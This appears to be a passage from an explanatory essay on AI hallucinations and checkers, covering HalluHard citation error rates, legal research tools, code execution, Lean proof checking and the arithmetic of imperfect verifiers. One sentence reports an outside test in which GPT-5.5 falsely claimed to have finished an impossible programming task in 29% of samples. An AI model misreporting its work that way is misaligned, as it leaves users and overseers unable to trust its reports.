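One cause is that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found. Most research papers are PDFs, so the models had to write about papers whose full text they hadn't seen. Opus cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. This probably explains part of Opus's lead, since an encyclopedia article is easy to open and read in full. A user who wants the original research might still prefer GPT-5.2's sources, though perhaps not what it writes about them.

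The judge makes mistakes too. Two postgraduate students checked whether the source supported each of more than 120 claims, and the judge agreed with their joint verdict 87.9% of the time. If it wrongly failed one supported claim in ten, even a perfect model would get a rate of 10%. So the 30% for Opus is approximate, but judging errors can't explain the drop from 84% to 30%.

The follow-up questions mattered because a model's earlier answers are part of its input in later turns. In the fields that needed citations, error rates rose in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared. Errors snowball in the same way within a single answer. In programming, error rates fell, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower, such as how to fix one function.

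More reasoning did not reliably help. On the legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% with the most. Opus's rate stayed at about 45% at every reasoning setting, while the number of different references it gave rose from 734 to 1,073.

### Legal research tools

Companies that sell legal databases were among the first to market retrieval as a cure for invented citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *Hallucination-Free?* by putting questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that draw on the companies' own collections of law. Between 17% and 33% of the answers contained a hallucination, meaning that the answer was wrong or the cited source didn't support it. The tests date from 2024, so the figures are out of date, but HalluHard found the same kind of error two years later.

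HalluHard is also the closest there is to a newer version of that test, since it took most of its legal questions from the Stanford study. With search, Opus failed on 33.0% of its legal claims and GPT-5.2 on 35.6%. These rates don't show that nothing has improved, because the Stanford figures are shares of whole answers, while HalluHard's are shares of single claims and come from general chatbots that search the open web, not specialized legal tools. If anything, the comparison favours the specialized tools, because if each claim has a 33% chance of failing and the failures are independent, only about 13% of answers with five claims have no faults.

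Retrieval may help less in law because recognizing that a rule applies is often harder than finding its text. One of the questions is whether a court should admit a witness's testimony that the defendant, the night before the alleged crime, had talked of visiting his mother 1,000 miles away. The rule of evidence is easy to find, but the model still has to recognize that it applies to this testimony.

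### Running the program

Retrieval adds text to the prompt, but the model may misuse that text. A checker checks the finished answer and can reject it.

Invented code is easy to reject because a computer can run it. HalluHard's examples include a call to `pandas.read_jsonl`, a function that the Python library pandas doesn't have. The name is plausible enough that a reader could easily miss the error, but Python stops with an error message when it reaches that line. The software calling the model can then add that message to the prompt and let the model try again. In their test, Fan and colleagues had a language model read the code and search the web instead of running it, so their rates describe what models write before anyone runs the code.

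A program that runs can still do the wrong thing. Programmers therefore write tests that compare its results with known correct ones, but tests cover only the cases somebody tried. If a program fails on a share f of all inputs, it passes k randomly chosen tests with probability

(1 − f)^k

A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes 100 tests 37% of the time and 300 tests 5% of the time. Running code also can't show that a package is safe, because criminals sometimes publish harmful packages under names that models tend to invent, and the installation then succeeds.

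The check has to use the computer's output rather than the model's description of what happened. Hetzscholdt cites an outside test in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples.

### Checking a proof

Mathematics has the strictest checkers. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks the proof and rejects any step, however convincing, that doesn't follow by fixed rules from the axioms or from something the kernel has already accepted.

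The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that every zero of this function, apart from the negative even numbers, has real part 1/2. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof found with Claude, and Lean checked every step.

Claude writes a proof with the same sampling loop that can produce a false birthday. Suppose it wrote a proof of 10 million lines, and each line had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. The chance that every line was right would be about e^(−10), or 1 in 22,000, so the proof would be worthless without a checker. A checker keeps wrong steps out of the finished proof, so the sampling error rate affects only how long the search takes.

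People still have to check that the formal theorem is the one they meant. If somebody had defined the function incorrectly, Lean would have accepted a correct proof of something else. People also have to check that the proof adds no axioms of its own and leaves no gaps, since Lean has a placeholder for steps the author hasn't proved yet. Software can list any added axioms and gaps, and the statement of a theorem is usually short enough for experts to read closely, so nobody has to read the proof line by line.

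### People, events and law

Lean can't check a birthday, because the axioms of mathematics don't imply when anyone was born. If someone entered "this person was born on 3 July" as an axiom, Lean would accept it and everything that follows from it.

Somebody has to consult a record to check the birth date. A birth register would be a good checker, but most registers are closed to strangers, and the entry may be wrong. Past events such as meetings are no easier to check, because we can't rerun them as we can a program, and the minutes contain only what someone wrote down.

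Law has good records, so a program can confirm that a decision exists and that a quotation appears in it word for word. The first check would have caught the invented cases in court filings. A program can't as easily settle whether the decision supports a lawyer's argument or whether a later ruling has weakened it, since judges themselves disagree about such questions.

Even without legal subtleties, people don't fully agree on whether a source supports a claim. The two students who marked claims for Fan and colleagues had the papers in front of them and disagreed on 7.5% of the claims. Marking ten answers took about ten hours.

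A language model can do this job faster and for much less money, but it also needs the source. Fan and colleagues compared their judge, which opens the full text, with an older one that reads only the short extracts on a search results page. Their judge agreed with the students on 87.9% of claims, and the older one agreed on 81.8%.

A checker that doesn't look anything up can reject true claims as well as accept false ones. *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination* (Churchill, 2026) describes a small company that uses a language model to filter AI news. The filter picked up an announcement from Anthropic about a standard for AI agents that operate laboratory equipment. The announcement included a claim that an agent had cut the time to re-lock a quantum computer's laser from 150 seconds to 6. The next stage of checking marked the announcement as a probable hallucination because it looked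 too odd to be real. Anthropic's page showed that it was real and only a couple of days old.

### What an imperfect checker is worth

A checker that makes mistakes can still be very useful. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time, and a checker passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Of 100 answers, the checker passes 57 of the 60 right ones and 4 of the 40 wrong ones. So the user sees 61 answers, about 93% of them right. The system replaces the other 39 answers, only 3 of which were right, with "I don't know".

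If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the score per 100 questions rises from 60 − 40 = 20 to 57 − 4 = 53. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, the score rises from 60 − 360 = −300 to 57 − 36 = 21, so the system goes from a net harm to a net benefit.

When the checker accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, whatever they were before. The final odds therefore depend heavily on how likely the model was to answer that question correctly in the first place.

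| Question | Right before checking | Accepted | Right among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 97% | 92% | 99.7% |
| The example above | 60% | 61% | 93% |
| Doubtful fact | 30% | 36% | 80% |
| Unknown birthday | 0.3% | 10% | 2.5% |

Nearly every date the checker accepts for the unknown birthday is wrong. A proof checker that accepts no false proofs doesn't have this problem. Even if 999,999 of a model's million attempted proofs were wrong, any proof the checker accepted would be correct.

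Checking also costs money. Suppose an answer costs 1 cent and a check that reads the sources costs 4 cents. Then 100 checked answers cost $5, and each right answer that reaches the user costs 8.8 cents instead of 1.7. Checking removes 36 wrong answers for $4, or about 11 cents each. That is well worth paying for a court filing, but probably not for a trivia question.

Sending rejected answers back to the model until one passes is harmless with Lean, but with an imperfect checker that judges each answer independently, every retry gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. If the model tries ten different wrong dates for the birthday that no source gives, and the checker passes each wrong date 10% of the time, at least one gets through about 65% of the time.

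Retries also reduce accuracy among accepted answers in the 60% example if the model repeats its errors, so that it is always right on 60 of the questions and always wrong on the other 40. Retrying the rejected answers once lowers the share of accepted answers that are right from 93% to 89%. With unlimited retries, every answer eventually passes, and the share falls to 60%.

The 10% figure is also an average over all wrong answers. A checker that learned from the same web pages as the model may pass "Sydney" as Australia's capital every time. If 10 of the 40 wrong answers are shared misconceptions like this, and the checker passes a tenth of the other 30, it accepts 13 wrong answers, and only 81% of the answers it accepts are right. A checker that looks up the capital in an atlas wouldn't share the mistake.
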